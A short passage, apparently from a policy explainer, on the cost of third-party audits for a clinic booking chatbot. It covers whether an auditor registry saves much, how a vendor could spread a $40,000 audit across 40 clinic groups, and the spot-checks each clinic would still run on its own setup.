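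A registry makes it cheaper to find an auditor, but not to hire one. Suppose an audit of the booking chatbot costs $40,000 and finding a suitable auditor costs another $2,000 in staff time. A registry that removed the search entirely would save the buyer less than 5% of the total. It is too early to know whether small organisations will use either California law, and a registry cannot by itself increase the number of competent auditors.

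An audit is more affordable if the product company commissions it for all its customers. If 40 clinic groups use the chatbot, the $40,000 fee comes to $1,000 each, which the company could add to its price. The auditor could test the instructions, the language model and the link to the booking system once, and every customer could read the report.

The clinic groups would still have some work to do, because each has its own calendar, opening hours and telephone numbers. The practice manager could send the chatbot 30 messages about symptoms and check that each one reaches a receptionist at the right clinic. That would take an afternoon, and she would have to repeat it whenever the supplier or the clinics changed something.
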